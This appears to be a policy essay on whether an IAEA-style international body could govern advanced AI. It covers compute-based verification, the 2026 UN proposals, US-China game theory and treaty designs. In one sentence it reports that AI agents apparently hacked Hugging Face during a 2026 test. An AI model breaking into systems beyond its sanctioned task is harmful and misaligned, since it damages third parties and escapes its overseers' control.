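Proposals for a stronger body often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI equivalent in 2023. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, argues that AI needs a dedicated institution now, as nuclear technology did when it exposed the limits of national regulation.

Much of the work of nuclear inspectors is bookkeeping. At a plant that handles plutonium, they calculate:

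missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left, so if inspectors measure only 104 kg, 1 kg is missing. A single shortfall of this size might just be measurement error, but one every month would be alarming, because the IAEA treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Inspectors also measure uranium's enrichment, which is the percentage made up of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%.

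For AI, the closest equivalent to uranium is computing power:

operations = chips × operations per second for each chip × share of full speed × seconds

For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of full speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The chips would pass that threshold in about 29 days, so a yearly inspection could easily come too late.

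### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors can test uranium to find out how enriched it is, but they can't tell by examining 10,000 chips whether the chips trained a dangerous model or answered customers' questions. They would need records of the computing itself, which could expose a company's secrets.

Bookkeeping also fails once a model exists. It can reveal a theft of plutonium because the plant has less afterwards, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so there is no loss to detect.

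A fixed limit on computing power would also become outdated as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁴ in a little over three years to stop models with the same ability. Many more organizations could reach the lower limit, so inspectors would have more places to check.

The political comparison is weaker still. The 1968 non-proliferation treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them and required the others to accept inspections. With AI, the leading countries are the ones that most need inspecting. IAEA inspectors do work alongside Chinese agencies in China, which *Local detours on a narrow path* considers a useful precedent for AI. But China is one of the five, and each of them chooses which of its facilities to open, so this cooperation doesn't show that China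 would let inspectors see what it most wants to hide.

The nuclear system also developed slowly. President Eisenhower proposed an agency in 1953, governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and the non-proliferation treaty took effect in 1970. For a long time inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991, governments negotiated stronger inspection powers, which the IAEA adopted in 1997.

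Nuclear inspections have had fairly good results. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Inspections weren't the only cause, since other things, including alliances with nuclear powers, also discouraged countries from building weapons.

### Could anyone check an AI agreement?

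Experts disagree about whether AI inspections could work. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because verification is practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and how easily people can build AI into other products.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, is more optimistic. Even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, it finds that countries could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances. Existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, while others would need major investment in new equipment.

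The two views conflict less than they seem to. Kozyulin was discussing a comprehensive ban, which would require inspectors to find AI in millions of devices, whereas an agreement on large training runs would require them to monitor far fewer places. The Oxford findings make such an agreement more plausible, but don't show that governments would pay for the equipment or let foreigners install it.

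Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) turn broad goals into checkable claims and discuss how to check them through oversight, proof or infrastructure. For instance, people might examine a developer's records, a developer might supply technical proof of what a computation did, or the data center's equipment might produce the evidence. The methods vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues say that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

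### The calls of 2026

The 2026 proposals range from a voluntary framework to a ban, and in most of them enforcement is the least settled part. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados. The framework could begin with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

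The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must extend to AI companies, comparing them to the makers of aircraft and medicines. Regulators can ground a plane or withdraw a medicine, but Guterres has not named anyone who could do the same to an AI model. He separately repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so even the UN's head does not want one agreement to cover everything.

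One year is enough time to agree on testing methods, but probably not to create an inspectorate with access to American and Chinese data centers. Governments can move faster after an accident. They adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and it took effect a month later. But that convention requires countries to warn others, which is much easier to accept than inspections. A similar convention for AI would be useful. According to Aguirre, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026. If the next victim is abroad, its government will need a quick warning from the country where the test took place.

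Participants in Barbados also wanted governments, companies and philanthropies to pay for regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. ICT4Peace (2026) recommends treating access to computing as infrastructure and paying for developing countries to take part in global governance. These proposals need money more than enforcement. Donors could make access conditional on following safety rules, as the non-proliferation treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. But this condition would give donors no influence over a country with plenty of its own chips.

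#### Regulating AI like nuclear weapons

Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat and one of eight candidates to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General, called in September for AI to be regulated in the same way as nuclear weapons (Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026)). She said that the United States and China would have to agree, and pointed to her friendship with Donald Trump. She admitted that Security Council paralysis is a problem, but did not commit to changing which countries have a veto.

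When the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China can each veto them. A copy of this system for AI could therefore punish a small country that trained a dangerous model, but not the United States or China, the two countries most likely to train one.

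Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organization that inspects chemical weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. These two examples suggest very different kinds of central body. Nuclear inspectors count material at known sites, whereas the World Health Organization relies mainly on governments to report outbreaks and cannot force them to let it in.

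#### Restraint between the United States and China

Other proposals start with the two leading countries, the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on advanced AI is the rational choice for each of them. Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) sets out their model, a set of constraints that countries can verify, report on and audit. Audits can detect cheating but don't punish it. If restraint benefits both countries, the obvious penalty for cheating is that the other country ends its own restraint.

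Whether that is enough depends on how quickly each side detects cheating. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 3 a year if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 5 if it races secretly while the other holds back. Once the other finds out, both race from then on. If each country values each year's payoff at 80% of the previous year's, holding back is worth 15 in total. Cheating is worth 14.8 if it stays secret for three years and 16.8 if it stays secret for four. Inspectors who detect cheating within three years therefore make holding back the better choice.

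With AI, however, one year of secret racing might produce a lasting lead. If the cheating country kept getting 5 every year, cheating would be worth 25, and the threat to resume racing would not deter it. The case for mutual restraint is therefore strongest if both countries expect that neither could control the winning system, because cheating would then gain them much less.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a U.S.-China pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. An article in War on the Rocks describes how countries could monitor compliance. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something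 looked wrong. The countries would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences. According to the article, this can't create a shared interest in restraint.

#### Stopping dangerous training

MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, outlines a much stricter agreement in its *Summary* (2026). Training runs above certain sizes would require monitoring, and governments would ban the largest. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms and hardware make dangerous training cheaper. It would start with the United States and China, and an Executive Council would have authority to amend it and verify compliance.

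Speed matters to this design, and a small council can change a limit faster than 193 governments can. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on the institute's research, considers penalties for violators ranging from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. But bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so each leading country would find it hard to believe such a threat from the other.

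Governments might accept a conditional treaty more easily than an immediate pause, because it would require less of them at the start. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause AI development once AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. But most of these institutes belong to governments, which could pressure them not to announce bad news, and China has no institute in the international network. The treaty would therefore need a rule for when institutes disagree.

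An article in Just Security notes that more than 300 experts and 90 organizations set the end of 2026 as a deadline for countries to agree on red lines for AI. With less than four weeks left, countries have not done so.

American institutions could become a center for governing AI even without an international agreement. According to Lawfare, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in July, modeled on the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves. The White House was reportedly reviewing a version of the idea. Such a body could quickly set rules for the leading American developers. Other countries would have to rely on those rules with little say in them, and China would have no reason to accept them.

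### How the tasks compare

The same institution need not do all six tasks, and the case for centralizing differs by task. The ratings below are judgments about the most advanced AI. The gain from centralizing is high where separate bodies would leave gaps that make the work much less useful. Inspection is the clearest example, since a developer could move its chips to a country covered by another inspectorate or by none. By contrast, several research projects or development funds can each do useful work even if they rarely communicate.

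Speed means how quickly the body must act once it exists. The last rating shows how much the task depends on both the United States and China taking part.

| Task | Gain from centralizing | Need for speed | Need for the leading states | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment | Medium | High | Low | Scientists can use published research, and a second report can catch mistakes in the first |
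| Rule-setting | Medium | Medium | High | Common rules prevent gaps, but mean little if the main developers are exempt |
| Inspection | High | High | High | Inspectors need a complete count of chips and must find a violation before training ends |
| Emergency response | High | Very high | High | Countries need one place to send warnings, and the leading states will often know first |
| Joint research | Medium | Low | Medium | Pooling pays for expensive projects, but the leading states have most of the chips and models |
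| Sharing of benefits | Low | Medium | Medium | Several funds can work side by side, though they need access to chips and models |
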